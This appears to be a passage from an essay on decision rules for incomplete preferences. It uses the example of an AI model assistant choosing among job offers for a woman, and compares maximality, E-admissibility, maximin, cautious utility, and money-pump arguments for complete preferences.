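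A graph with career on one axis and home on the other shows why. The lotteries between A and B form a straight line on which the career and home scores add up to 12. C's scores add up to only 10, so C lies below the line, and some of the lotteries on the line are better than C for both career and home. A job with scores of 7 and 7 lies above the line and ranks first when career and home have equal weights.

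The agreement can fail if the set of functions isn't closed. Suppose a designer excludes A′ by allowing only weights strictly between 0 and 1. If the available options lie on a smooth curve, as in the earlier example about Aumann utilities, the option with the best career is unbeaten but doesn't come first under any allowed weight. Schervish and colleagues construct a similar case with probabilities in place of weights. They also prove that the agreement holds for an open set, which contains none of its boundary, when the options are lotteries over a finite list.

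Their other exception has only three basic options and a set of probabilities that contains part but not all of its boundary. One option is not best under any probability in the set, yet no lottery over the other two is better under every probability in the set. This exception depends on their stricter definition of a beaten option. Under the definition used here, that option is beaten, because one of the other two is a sure payoff that is never worse and is better under most of the probabilities.

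### Must choices reduce to pairs?

The disagreement about C is part of a wider dispute about whether comparing options two at a time is enough. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) proves that, among rules that satisfy a certain continuity condition, choices between pairs determine all other choices exactly when the rule is maximality. Under maximality, an option is permissible on a long list whenever it is permissible against each rival separately.

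In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi denies that we can always evaluate choices this way, and illustrates this with the difference between options that are second worst and those that are not. C comes between A and B on both functions whether it scores 5 and 5 or 7 and 7. In the first case it is close to the worse job on each function, and in the second closer to the better one. Pairwise comparisons of the three jobs are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those comparisons must treat both versions of C alike.

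Seamus Bradley thinks that Levi's rule has a worse problem. He endorses a condition he calls union consistency, which says that an option permissible on each of two lists should also be permissible on the combined list. Maximality satisfies this condition, but E-admissibility doesn't. C is E-admissible when the only alternative is A or when it is B, but not when both are available. An AI that was about to accept C over A would have to drop C on hearing about B, even though the woman doesn't prefer B to C.

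A defender of Levi can explain the change. A weighting ranks C above A only if the weight on career is below 3/8, and any such weighting gives B a value above 7. Once B is available, every weighting that ranked C above A therefore ranks B above both. But the woman has no weighting, so an opponent can answer that C was permissible simply because she didn't prefer A to it, and she doesn't prefer B to it either.

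Levi's rule requires a choice to be best under at least one way of settling the conflict between the chooser's values, while maximality requires only that she not prefer another available job. If she expects to settle the conflict eventually, she has a reason to follow Levi's rule, because whatever weights she arrives at, she will then think she should have taken A or B instead of C. That reason is weaker if she will never settle the conflict.

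Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, defend a condition that supports Levi's position. An option that would be impermissible if all lotteries over the options were available should also be impermissible without them. E-admissibility satisfies this condition, but maximality violates it, because C becomes impermissible only when the coin toss is available. Bradley finds the condition odd, since a longer list of options seems irrelevant to someone choosing from a shorter one. His objection is reasonable if the woman can't randomise. But an AI with both offers open can nearly always toss a coin, so in practice C remains permissible only if her preferences violate independence and she doesn't prefer the toss.

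Seidenfeld and colleagues also show that pairwise comparisons lose information about beliefs. In their example, two medical experts agree that whether a patient has an allergy is independent of the weather. One expert puts the chance of an allergy at 40% and of sunshine at 20%, and the other puts them at 60% and 80%. One treatment works only if the patient has no allergy, and another works only if she has one. A third option uses the first treatment in cloudy weather and the second in sunshine, for a fee of 0.01 on a scale where success is worth 1. Each expert values one treatment at 0.6, the other at 0.4 and the weather plan at 0.55.

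Neither expert would choose the weather plan, but neither simple treatment beats it, because each expert ranks it above one of them. Maximality therefore permits it. Levi's rule also permits it if the set includes the average of the experts' probabilities, and rejects it only if averages are left out. Under this average, sunshine is a sign of an allergy, which neither expert believes, and both simple treatments are worth 0.5. The example is a good reason to be careful about averaging beliefs, but a weaker one for tastes, since an even compromise between career and free time is an ordinary attitude.

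### Conditions that both rules meet or break

The two rules agree on most other conditions. Both satisfy contraction consistency, which requires a permissible option to stay permissible when other options become unavailable. Bradley's example of a violation is a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then switches to steak when the waiter says the fish has run out. Both rules also satisfy independence, because mixing every option with the same lottery in the same proportion does not change how any of the utility functions ranks the options.

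Under either rule, an AI can also consider a finite list of offers in batches. It can discard the impermissible offers in each batch, compare the remaining ones at the end, and reach the same result as if it had considered all the offers together. This works only if the offers kept from earlier batches are still available.

Both rules violate what economists call expansion consistency, which requires that if two options are both permissible on a short list, a longer list that includes them should permit both or neither. A and B are both permissible, but adding A+, which has a grander job title, rules out A but not B. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, thinks this is the right result, and Seamus Bradley agrees. The condition makes sense only if options that are permissible together are equally good, but A and B are not equally good.

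Neither rule guarantees that a lottery over permissible options is itself permissible. Suppose again that C scores 7 and 7, so that both rules permit A, B and C. A coin toss between A and B scores 6 and 6, so C beats it. An AI that picked between A and B at random by tossing a coin would get her a permissible job either way, but it would have chosen a lottery that she ranks below a job she could have had for certain.

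### When indifference does not carry over

Everything so far assumes transitive preferences. Richard Bradley argues that people with incomplete preferences need not have transitive ones, and he proposes a rule for them called strong maximality. His example is a teacher who gives three students a range of marks in each subject.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
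| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two marks as equal when their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English marks overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equal, because each is clearly better at one subject. She leaves Ann and Carol unranked, because their marks overlap in both. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, but Bradley thinks rationality doesn't require this.

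Maximality lets the teacher choose Ann or Carol for a prize but not Bob, even though she considers Bob exactly as good as Carol. Strong maximality removes this mismatch. The teacher first eliminates every student whom another student beats, then everyone she considers equal to an eliminated student, and repeats the second step until nobody else drops out. She eliminates Bob, then Carol, and gives Ann the prize.

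Bradley proves that, for a finite set of options, strong maximality always leaves at least one option to choose if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. This condition rules out any cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. It is weaker than transitivity but still guarantees that the preferences have a complete and transitive extension.

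Strong maximality and maximality permit the same options when preferences are transitive, as they are whenever a set of utility functions represents them. The difference between the rules could matter to an AI that works directly from the comparisons a woman has stated. Suppose she has said that she prefers one job to a second and finds the second exactly as good as a third, but has never compared the first with the third. Strong maximality rules out the third job while the second is available. If the second employer withdraws, the third job becomes permissible, although nothing about it has changed. An AI that assumes transitivity would reject the third job in both cases. If the AI isn't sure that her preferences are transitive, it could ask her to compare the first job with the third.

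### How much this leaves to the AI

Both rules forbid some clear mistakes. Neither lets the AI accept A− when A is available, and with Seamus Bradley's repair, neither lets it accept A′. But both rules allow one assistant to accept A for the woman and another to accept B, and maximality also allows a third to accept C.

The number of permissible options can grow quickly as the utility set grows. Suppose she has ten offers and two utility functions that rank them independently. List the offers from the highest career-weighted number to the lowest. An offer is unbeaten exactly when its home-weighted number is higher than that of every offer above it on the list. For the offer in position $i$, the chance of this is $1/i$, so the expected number of unbeaten offers is

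$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{10} \approx 2.9.$$

The same argument gives about 5.1 unbeaten offers with three functions and 8.1 with five. Real offers are probably less evenly matched, because a good job tends to be good in several ways. Seamus Bradley expects that when indecision is moderate, ruling out beaten options will often settle the choice.

Bradley nevertheless considers maximality too permissive, because it permits options that another option almost beats. For example, suppose one bet on a coin of unknown bias pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays a tiny sum for certain, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet looks foolish, but the first doesn't beat it for someone who hasn't ruled out a coin that can never land heads, since the second bet would then pay more. E-admissibility permits the second bet for the same reason. Bradley concludes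 that being unbeaten is necessary for a rational choice but not sufficient, and that every stricter rule he examines is also flawed.

The corresponding job would have a slightly more impressive title than A and no free evenings. Its career-weighted number would be 10.01 and its home-weighted number 0. Both rules let an AI accept this job even when A is available, although it is better than A only if career has more than about 99.5% of the weight.

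A defender of the rules can reply that this permissiveness comes from the woman's own preferences. If the utility set represents those preferences exactly, an AI that follows either rule, with the repair, never takes a job when she prefers another available one. If she protests that A is obviously better than the job with no free evenings, then she does rank the two, and the fault is in the AI's model of her rather than in the rule, because the utility set should not have included a function that puts so much weight on career.

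The reply is sound if the set is exactly right, but an AI will rarely have such a set. Extra functions make an AI that acts on unanimity do less, while they give an AI that follows maximality more freedom to choose for her. In the extreme, an AI that knew nothing about her and included every possible function could accept any job, because of its own ignorance rather than her indecision. An AI that chooses among unbeaten options therefore needs to know which gaps in the preferences are really hers.

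Even with the right set of utility functions, both rules let the AI give up A for the earlier gamble with a 40% chance of B and a 60% chance of A−, because the gamble scores 4.6 on the home-weighted function and A scores only 2.

The woman may also choose things for herself that an assistant may not choose for her. Sen's latitude to choose any option that is not beaten belongs to the person whose own reasons don't settle the choice. When Ashraf saves Nineveh or the thousand people, the decision is his, and nobody can accuse him of ignoring his own values. If an AI accepts B for the woman without asking her, it can truthfully say that she didn't prefer A, but she has lost the chance to decide what kind of life to have.

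A permitted choice doesn't reveal a preference either, whether she or the AI makes it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* points out that an agent that could have followed any of several plans may look afterwards as if it strictly preferred the one it followed. So an AI that has accepted A for her should not record that she prefers A to B.

The rules are easier to defend when the AI uses them to draw up a shortlist and she makes the final choice. It can then remove A− and A′ without asking, and show her A and B. It should probably show her C as well, even though Levi's rule excludes it. The case for excluding C depends on the assumption that she prefers a coin toss between A and B to C, even though she ranks C below neither of them. Reading about one more offer is also a much smaller burden than losing a job she might have wanted.

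## Selecting one option from those that remain

Suppose A, B and C remain on the woman's shortlist, all three employers want an answer tonight, and she is asleep on a flight. Her preferences rule out only A−, so an AI that has to act before she lands needs another rule to choose among the three.

### Five rules for three jobs

A rule with fixed weights works like an AI with a single Aumann utility. It accepts A if the weight on career is 0.6, and B if the weight is 0.4.

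Maximin judges each option by the lowest number that any function gives it, and picks the option whose lowest number is highest. The lowest number is 2 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C, so maximin picks C. This rule is attractive because the option it picks does not do very badly on any of her concerns.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best available one on each function, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. A falls short by 0 on career and 8 on home, B by 8 and 0, and C by 5 on both, so the rule also picks C.

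Both rules therefore select C, the only job on the list that a fair coin toss between A and B beats. If the AI is allowed to toss a coin, neither rule selects C, because the toss scores 6 on each function and falls short by only 4.

The AI could also pick at random. Giving each job an equal chance scores about 5.7 on both functions, which is again worse than a coin toss between A and B. The odds also depend on how the AI counts the options. If A's employer offers the same job in two identical departments and the AI counts them separately, A's chance rises from a third to a half.

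Finally, the AI could apply a second criterion to the unbeaten options only, such as the earliest start date, which the woman doesn't care about. Suppose A− starts first, then B, then A, then C. An AI that looked only at dates would take A−, but one that first removes the beaten offers takes B. Removing them first protects her within a single choice, but not if the offers arrive in pairs, because the rule then takes B over A, A− over B, and A over A−, which is a cycle.

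Removing beaten options first also helps with maximin and minimax regret. Offer A+, which has a grander job title than A, has the same home-weighted number. Both rules rank the two jobs by that number, so A+ and A come out tied, although she prefers A+.

### How the scale decides

Each function in the utility set can have its own zero and unit, so multiplying all the home-weighted numbers by ten does not change the woman's preferences. A now has utilities of 10 and 20, B has 2 and 100, and C has 5 and 50.

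| Rule | Original numbers | Home-weighted numbers × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on career | A (6.8) | B (41.2) |
| Maximin | C (lowest number 5) | A (lowest number 10) |
| Minimax regret | C (largest shortfall 5) | B (largest shortfall 8) |
| Random pick | one in three each | one in three each |
| Earliest start date | B | B |

Maximin and minimax regret agreed before the change, but now maximin selects A and minimax regret selects B. The larger home-weighted numbers make shortfalls at home look larger, which favours B under minimax regret. A's lowest number is also no longer the one for home, which favours A under maximin. Maximin selects C only if the multiplier is between 0.4 and 2.5, and minimax regret only if it is between 0.625 and 1.6. Maximin also depends on where the zero of each scale is set. Adding 8 to every home-weighted number would make it select A, although the shortfalls and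 the differences between weighted sums would stay the same.

Allowing lotteries over the three jobs doesn't remove the problem. With the new numbers, maximin ranks A for certain above any lottery, while minimax regret selects a lottery that gives a 1 in 11 chance of A and otherwise gives B.

One remedy is to give every function the same range, so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1:

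$$\hat u(x) = \frac{u(x) - \min u}{\max u - \min u}.$$

A now scores 1 and 0, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 3/8 on both, whatever scale the designer started with. With equal weights, A and B tie at 0.5.

Now suppose A− is also on the list. The lowest home-weighted number falls from 2 to 1, so A's rescaled number for home rises from 0 to 1/9 and its average rises to about 0.56, while B's average stays at 0.5. Adding an offer that the woman would never take while A was open has led to A being chosen. B's employer could get B chosen in the same way, by adding a slightly worse version of B.

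The AI can prevent this by removing beaten offers before it rescales. But an unbeaten offer can have the same effect. The job with the slightly more impressive title and no free evenings, which scores 10.01 and 0, raises A's average to about 0.60 and leaves B's at 0.5. Minimax regret depends on which offers are on the list even without rescaling. If a fourth job scored 0 on career and 19 on home, the largest shortfall would be 17 for A, 14 for C and 9 for B, so the rule would switch from C to B.

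A designer could fix the range once, using the best and worst jobs that the woman might realistically get. The choice would then depend on the designer's list of jobs instead of tonight's. Giving the functions equal ranges and equal weights also assumes that going from worst to best matters as much for her career as for her free time, and she couldn't answer nearly the same question herself.

### Leaving it to chance

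Picking at random avoids the problem of scale because it uses no numbers. However, *Randomization vs. Selection* (Danan, 2010) shows that someone who systematically randomises between options she can't rank may lose money through a chain of decisions. Deliberately selecting one of the options avoids these losses.

For example, suppose the woman holds A, and the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to swap it for B. If it gets B, it tosses again when somebody offers A− in exchange. Overall, there is a 1 in 4 chance that she ends up with A−, although she started with A and prefers it. This can't happen if the AI randomises only between options that she finds equally good, because swapping between such options never leaves her with a worse one.

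An AI can get most of the benefit of chance without this risk by randomising once and sticking with the result. For example, it could draw one of the complete rankings that keep A above A−. If it drew a weight instead, the odds would again depend on the scale of the utility functions. Suppose every career weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A and B then have even chances with the original numbers, but A's chance drops to about 9% if the home-weighted numbers are multiplied by ten.

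### Measuring every option in money

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, keep the idea of a worst case but convert every value into money before comparing. The certainty equivalent of a lottery $p$ under a function $v$, written $c(p,v)$, is the sure sum that $v$ ranks equal to $p$. A cautious person values the lottery at the lowest of these sums:

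$$V(p) = \inf_{v \in U} c(p, v).$$

"Inf" means the minimum or, if there is no minimum, the limit that the values approach from above. In their example, a lottery pays \$0 or \$10,000 with equal chances, and someone thinks it could plausibly be worth anything from \$3,500 to \$4,500 to her. If she is cautious, she will pay at most \$3,500 for it.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive this rule from incomplete preferences. Suppose a person's preferences over money lotteries have a utility set in which every function rises with money. She wants a complete ranking that keeps all her judgments that one lottery is at least as good as another. She also wants the ranking to treat a sure sum as at least as good as a lottery whenever she can't say that the lottery is at least as good as the sum, or, in their words, "when in doubt, go with certainty." They prove that exactly one ranking meets both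 conditions, and it values each lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent over the same utility set.

The 2015 theorem covers only lotteries over money, so it does not apply to careers. In *Caution and Reference Effects*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) extend the rule to bundles of several goods, including money. To apply it to the jobs, suppose the woman is unemployed, which scores 0 on both functions. Suppose also that each £10,000 a year of income she receives while unemployed adds 2 to the career-weighted function and 1 to the home-weighted one.

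| Option | Career-weighted | Home-weighted | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £50,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| B | £10,000 | £100,000 | £10,000 |
| C | £25,000 | £50,000 | £25,000 |
| Coin toss between A and B | £30,000 | £60,000 | £30,000 |

The AI picks C from the three jobs, or the coin toss if it can toss a coin. Multiplying the home-weighted function by ten raises A's value from 2 to 20 and the value of £10,000 from 1 to 10, so A is still worth £20,000. The lowest sum is the largest income that she would definitely give up for the job. It depends only on her preferences, so rescaling a function doesn't change it. An AI could ask her directly what it is.

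The rule needs a good that every function values, and the choice of good can affect the result. Suppose the AI measured the jobs in days of holiday instead, and each extra day added 0.1 to the career-weighted function and 0.4 to the home-weighted one. The lowest values would be 5 days for A, 20 for B and 12.5 for C, so the AI would pick B. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing money is "not entirely without loss". Another unit gives the same ranking if the person has no doubt about its value in money, as with dollars and euros, but the woman's two functions place different money values on a day of holiday.

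She may also refuse or be unable to price her free time, which leaves the AI with no sums to compare. Even when the AI can use the cautious ranking, it should remove beaten offers first, because the ranking can turn a strict preference, such as hers for A+ over A, into a tie at £20,000.

#### Buying low and selling high

The 2024 paper uses caution to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Suppose someone isn't sure whether a mug is worth \$1 or \$2, and has one utility function for each value. When she buys, the worst case is that the mug is worth only \$1, so she pays at most \$1. When she sells, the worst case is that she gives up something worth \$2, so she asks for \$2. Both functions treat gains and losses alike, whereas the usual explanation is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

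The paper cites experiments in which the endowment effect was not correlated with people's reluctance to accept even bets. If a general dislike of losses explained both, they should be correlated. It also cites evidence that the effect is weaker for familiar goods and that information can reduce it. These findings support caution as a description of how people behave, but they don't show that an assistant should behave the same way.

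An AI that used a model of the endowment effect to choose for someone would again favour the status quo. The model values changes from a reference point, which might be what she has now or what she expects. If the reference point is job A, swapping it for B loses 8 on the career-weighted function, equivalent to £40,000 a year, so the AI refuses unless someone pays her that much. If the reference point is B, the AI demands £80,000 to swap back. It would keep her in whichever of A, B and C she held, as the unanimity rule would. Unlike that rule, the model can select one offer when several are better than what she has.

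Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues defend using the lowest value against the objection that it is too pessimistic. They reply that the set contains only the functions the person herself finds plausible, and that a milder version can blend each of them with one central function. This works for a person who knows which function is central for her, but an AI would have to pick that function, which again amounts to choosing weights.

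The "cautious" rule and plain maximin both guard against the worst utility function, not the worst result. The earlier gamble, with a 40% chance of B and a 60% chance of A−, scores 6.2 on career and 4.6 on home, so its lowest value is £31,000, well above the £20,000 for A. Plain maximin also ranks it above A. Under either rule, she would give up a job she has in hand for a 60% risk of one she considers definitely worse.

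### What a complete ranking costs

The cautious ranking violates independence. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues regard that as a merit, because many people violate it too. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of 95 subjects chose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. More than half of the subjects made this choice and also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Together these choices violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a 75% chance of getting nothing mixed into each option.

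Two utility functions, $-e^{-0.0002x}$ and $x^{0.8}$, are enough to produce this pattern. The lowest certainty equivalent they give for the 80% chance of 4,000 is about 2,904, which is less than the sure 3,000. For the second pair, the lowest values are about 535 for the chance of 4,000 and 530 for the chance of 3,000. An AI with this ranking would take the sure sum if both offers were firm, but the riskier one if each had a 75% chance of falling through.

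*Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) shows that better design can't avoid every such drawback. The paper studies rules that combine the utility sets of a group's members into one ranking, and its theorem also covers a group of one. Suppose a rule ranks two options equally whenever every function gives them the same utility, and compares any two options using only the utilities that the functions give to those two. If its rankings are always complete and satisfy independence, it must rank all options equally.

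To see why, suppose the woman has a third function, which gives most weight to living near her family. One possible change in her life raises the career and home functions by 8 each and lowers the family function by 8. Once the utility set includes all weighted averages of the three functions, its members give this change every value from −8 to 8, and they give the opposite change the same range of values. A rule that uses only these values has no basis for favouring either change, so a complete ranking must place them equal. By independence, both must also be ranked equal to no change, which lies halfway between them.

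The same argument applies to a change that raises everything except career, and to one that raises everything except home. By independence, a lottery that gives each of the three changes a one-third chance must also be level with making no change. But two of the changes raise each function's value by 8 and the third lowers it by 8. The lottery therefore has an average gain of 8/3 under all three functions, which all rank it above making no change.

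A designer therefore has to give something up. The unanimity rule is incomplete. Fixed weights require more than the two options' utility numbers, because the AI must know which function each number comes from. Maximin violates independence. For a single person, it is the rule that remains in Danan's framework if the ranking must be complete and favour mixtures of options it ranks equal.

He also describes a less pessimistic version that puts a weight $\alpha$ on the lowest number and $1-\alpha$ on the highest. A and B are then both worth $10 - 8\alpha$, so the AI picks C only if $\alpha$ is above 5/8. Otherwise A and B tie for first place, and the AI still can't choose between them.

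### Two rankings in one system

An AI can have both an honest ranking with gaps and a decisive one without them. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives a person two such rankings. The first is based on objective rationality and may have gaps. A choice is objectively rational if she can convince others that she is right to make it. The second is based on subjective rationality, which requires that others can't convince her that she is wrong, and it has no gaps because she eventually has to decide.

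The model is about incomplete beliefs, such as the woman's beliefs about the start-up, whose expected utility lies between 3 and 6. The objective ranking works like Bewley's, so it leaves the start-up unranked against the steady job, which is worth 5. The subjective ranking uses the lowest expected utility, which is 3 for the start-up, so she takes the steady job.

Two conditions connect the rankings. Consistency requires that if one option is at least as good as another in the first ranking, it is also at least as good in the second. Caution requires that an option with a known value be at least as good as an uncertain one in the second ranking, unless the uncertain one is at least as good in the first. Together with more standard conditions, these imply that both rankings use the same set of probabilities. In the first, one option is at least as good as another when its expected utility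 is at least as high under every probability in the set. The second compares options by their lowest expected utility across the set.

Gilboa and colleagues describe Caution as much more demanding than Consistency. Under Caution, she would take a steady job worth only 3.1, even though the start-up could be worth as much as 6. If the second ranking has to satisfy independence as well as Consistency, it uses a single probability from the set. At 45%, for example, the start-up is worth 4.5, which is less than a steady job worth 5 but more than one worth 3.1. The first ranking gives no reason to choose 45% over any other probability in the range.

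A two-stage AI would use the first ranking to remove any offer ranked below another, and the second to choose among the rest when it had to. It could justify rejecting A− by citing the woman's preferences. If it accepted A instead of B, it could say only that a fallback rule had picked A and that her preferences didn't forbid it. Danan proposes a similar process for social decisions, which follows coherent guidance first and uses a less coherent but decisive rule when that guidance doesn't settle the choice.

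The model needs changes before it can apply to the woman's tastes. It assumes that a person can rank all sure outcomes, so someone who is unsure about a gamble can always fall back on something whose value is clear. A, B and C are all sure outcomes and she can't rank them, so the cautious rule for tastes needs money. A deeper difference is that both rankings in the original model belong to the same person, whereas when an AI decides for the woman, the first ranking is hers but the second may come from a software company.

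A designer who can't decide on a fallback rule might combine several. Girlanda (2014), in *From Preferences to Choice*, studies a person with incomplete beliefs who considers a finite number of ways to complete her ranking. If she ranks one option above another whenever all the completed rankings do, then under some technical conditions her final ranking must be a weighted combination of them. He also shows that only a very cautious person ends up with the worst-case rule of Gilboa and colleagues.

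In the job example, an AI could combine maximin with the rule that puts a weight of 0.6 on career. A is worth 2 under the first rule and 6.8 under the second, while C is worth 5 under both. The AI picks A if the second rule has more than 62.5% of the weight, and C otherwise. The AI now has to decide how to weigh the two rules instead of how to weigh her career against her free time, and she is even less likely to have an opinion about the rules.

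### Who should supply the missing ranking

Ruth Chang, who thinks that two careers can be on a par, has also argued that a person can settle such a choice by committing herself to one of them. When her existing reasons don't favour either career, her commitment gives her a new reason to pursue the one she chose. Commitment can't make A− better than A, because her existing reasons already settle that comparison.

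A sceptic would say that nobody can create a reason just by deciding to have one, and that what Chang calls commitment is an arbitrary pick followed by loyalty to it. On either account, the woman has to make the commitment herself, and an AI that accepts A because of a 0.6 weight hasn't made it for her. She may come to embrace A later, as people do with careers they fell into by accident, but the AI will have given her no other career to embrace. This is a strong reason for an AI to show her A, B and C and let her choose, at least when the choice will shape her life.

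Most choices won't justify asking her. Suppose an assistant makes 200 small choices a day for her, and she can't rank the options in 3% of them, the share of unranked pairs in the word-of-the-day experiment. If it asked her about each of these, it would interrupt her six times a day, often about things like which brand of printer paper to buy. She would soon tell it to stop asking, or answer without thinking, and her answers would then reveal little about what she wants.

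She can avoid most of these questions by choosing the fallback rule herself. She might tell the AI to take the cheapest unbeaten option for purchases under £20, and one that can be returned for larger purchases. Rules are harder to judge in the abstract than products are, though. Maximin, for example, seems less prudent once one sees that it selects C over A and B. An AI could help by showing her what each rule would have chosen in some of her past decisions.

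Even when the AI leaves a choice to her, it influences the result by deciding which job comes first and whether the description opens with the salary or the hours. Marketing researchers have found that people choose an option more often when a slightly worse version of it is next to it, much as A− tipped the rescaled numbers towards A. Removing beaten offers from the list helps prevent this effect and saves her time. The AI can also put the jobs in random order and describe each one under the same headings. It will still have some influence, but far less than if it decided for her.

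An AI that uses its fallback rule only when a deadline arrives also has less reason to steer her than one that has already ranked A and B.

Some choices, like the one tonight, have to be made without her. The AI should first look for an action that keeps her options open. If she can accept B and withdraw tomorrow without harming anyone, accepting it keeps that job available, and she would lose it if the AI didn't reply. The AI might also accept A and C for her, although employers who rely on her acceptance could fairly complain. If accepting one job means giving up the others, the AI should use whatever rule she chose in advance.

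If she never chose one, the designer's default determines the choice for her and everyone else with the same gap in their preferences. A default weight of 0.6 on career would steer all of them into jobs like A. Drawing a ranking at random for each person and then keeping to it would be just as arbitrary for her, but it wouldn't push a whole population towards the same kind of life.

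## Sequences of choices and the pressure to complete preferences

When job offers arrive one at a time, as they often do, the woman can follow a rule that avoids mistakes within each choice and still end up with a job she ranks below one she could have had.

An AI that may take any unbeaten option at each step can end up with something worse than it started with, even if it doesn't choose by tossing a coin. It can swap A for B and later B for A−. Each swap is permissible, but A− has lower utility than A on both functions.

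An AI that leaves the status quo only for options that every function ranks higher would have refused to give up A. But suppose she holds A−, and A's employer recruits only from B's staff. This AI refuses to swap A− for B, so she never gets the chance to take A. Both functions rank the plan of moving from A− to B and then to A above staying put, but each move raises one function and lowers the other.

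### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

A money pump is a series of trades through which an agent ends up paying for what it could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses such series to argue that incomplete preferences are irrational. Gustafsson grants that the swaps from A to B to A− pose little threat to an agent with incomplete preferences, because nothing forces it to make the last swap. If it stops at B, it has only exchanged A for B. He therefore constructs a series in which such an agent must lose, provided it reasons as he thinks it should.

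The series includes two more jobs: B−, which is slightly worse than B and scores 1 and 9, and A−−, which is slightly worse than A− and scores 8 and 0. The woman can't rank any version of A against any version of B. She holds A, and the series ends as soon as the AI accepts an offer.

| Offer | If the AI accepts | If the AI declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− | offer 3 |
| 3 | B | offer 4 |
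| 4 | B− | she keeps A |

Gustafsson reasons backwards from the last offer, where the AI chooses between A and B−. The human can't rank these, so the AI might end up with either. Declining B could therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and couldn't lead to anything better than B, so the AI should accept B. The second offer is then a choice between A−− and B, and again either might result. Declining A− at the start could therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and couldn't lead to anything better. So the AI accepts A−, although it could have kept A by declining every offer.

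The argument has these premises:

1. A gap survives some small worsening of either option. Gustafsson treats it as part of the definition of a gap that this holds for at least one of the two, and assumes that it then holds for the other. The woman's gap between A and B passes both tests.
2. It is irrational to make a series of choices that ends in A− when one could have kept A for free.
3. Only the options that are still available matter to a choice. Once A is gone, having given it up has no bearing on whether to take B or A−.
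4. If a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it is, unless the person's beliefs or preferences were irrational already.
5. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the person in fact goes on to choose.
6. An agent should predict its later choices and reason backwards from them, at least for situations that it can reach without acting irrationally.
7. Series like this one are possible, and preferences that force a loss in a possible series are irrational.

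The caution about declining B and A− follows from these. Suppose the AI swaps A for B and then B for A−. The series is irrational, so one of the swaps must be. The second swap isn't irrational, because A is gone by then and she can't rank B and A−, so the first must be. Since later choices don't affect whether an earlier one was rational, swapping A for B is irrational even if the AI then keeps B. Gustafsson concludes that an agent should never give up A for a choice between B and A−.

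This caution can't always prevent a loss. If the AI must first choose between two pairs of offers (A− and B, or A and B−), each pair contains a job that is worse than one in the other pair. The AI might then end up with A− if it picks the first pair, or B− if it picks the second. Gustafsson adds that someone could repeat the four-offer series many times, until the agent would pay a large sum to be left alone.

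The questionable premise is that only available options matter. Gustafsson defends it by calling the lost option a sunk cost. Honouring a sunk cost is usually a mistake because it leads people to choose something worse now for the sake of the past. But keeping B instead of taking A− isn't worse for the woman, so the AI loses nothing by choosing B because A was once available. An AI that will reliably do this can accept B without risking ending up with A−. Gustafsson considers a person who is certain that she will break the tie in favour of B, and replies that his premises apply however certain she is. He acknowledges that the argument fails if it would be irrational for her to abandon her tie-breaking rule, but calling this irrational contradicts the premise about available options. His series therefore shows that an agent with gaps can't satisfy all of his other premises. A designer can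 respond by dropping one of those premises and keeping the gaps.

Gustafsson also argues that completeness isn't too much to ask of a limited mind. A person doesn't need to store a ranking of every pair of options if she can rank two options when she compares them, much as a calculator can add numbers without having stored their sum. This answers a worry about memory, but it doesn't help with A and B, which the woman has already compared for weeks.

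### Remembering and planning

Philosophers use money pumps to argue that rationality requires people to have complete preferences. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* observes that AI safety researchers often want to conclude instead that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. It also points out that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, depend on substantive assumptions that might be false. The prediction about AI follows only if advanced systems would not use any rule that prevents money-pump losses while leaving their preferences incomplete.

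Thornley offers such a rule, under which the agent never settles on an option that it ranks strictly below one it has turned down. An AI that gave up A for B will keep B when offered A−. In Gustafsson's series, the rule forbids accepting A− or A−−, since either would mean giving up A for something worse. It also forbids B− once the AI has declined B, so the woman ends up with A or B.

Memory doesn't help the AI that holds A− and refuses B, because it has never turned down anything better than A−. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley gives a more general rule, which he calls Caprice. The agent compares whole sequences of trades. It rules out a sequence if another available sequence has a result that is at least as good according to every utility function and better according to at least one, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. The table lists the jobs the woman can end up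 with under each rule.

| Rule | Holds A, then offers of B and A− | Holds A−, and B leads to an offer of A |
|---|---|---|
| Any unbeaten option at each step | A, B or A− | A, B or A− |
| Unanimity at each step | A | A− |
| Nothing worse than a declined option | A or B | A, B or A− |
| Comparing whole sequences | A or B | A or B |

The memory rule needs a qualification for unexpected events. Suppose the AI gives up A for B, B's employer then goes bankrupt, and only A− and unemployment are left. She ranks both below A, so the rule, taken literally, forbids both. An AI should use its memory only to choose among options that she doesn't rank below another option still available.

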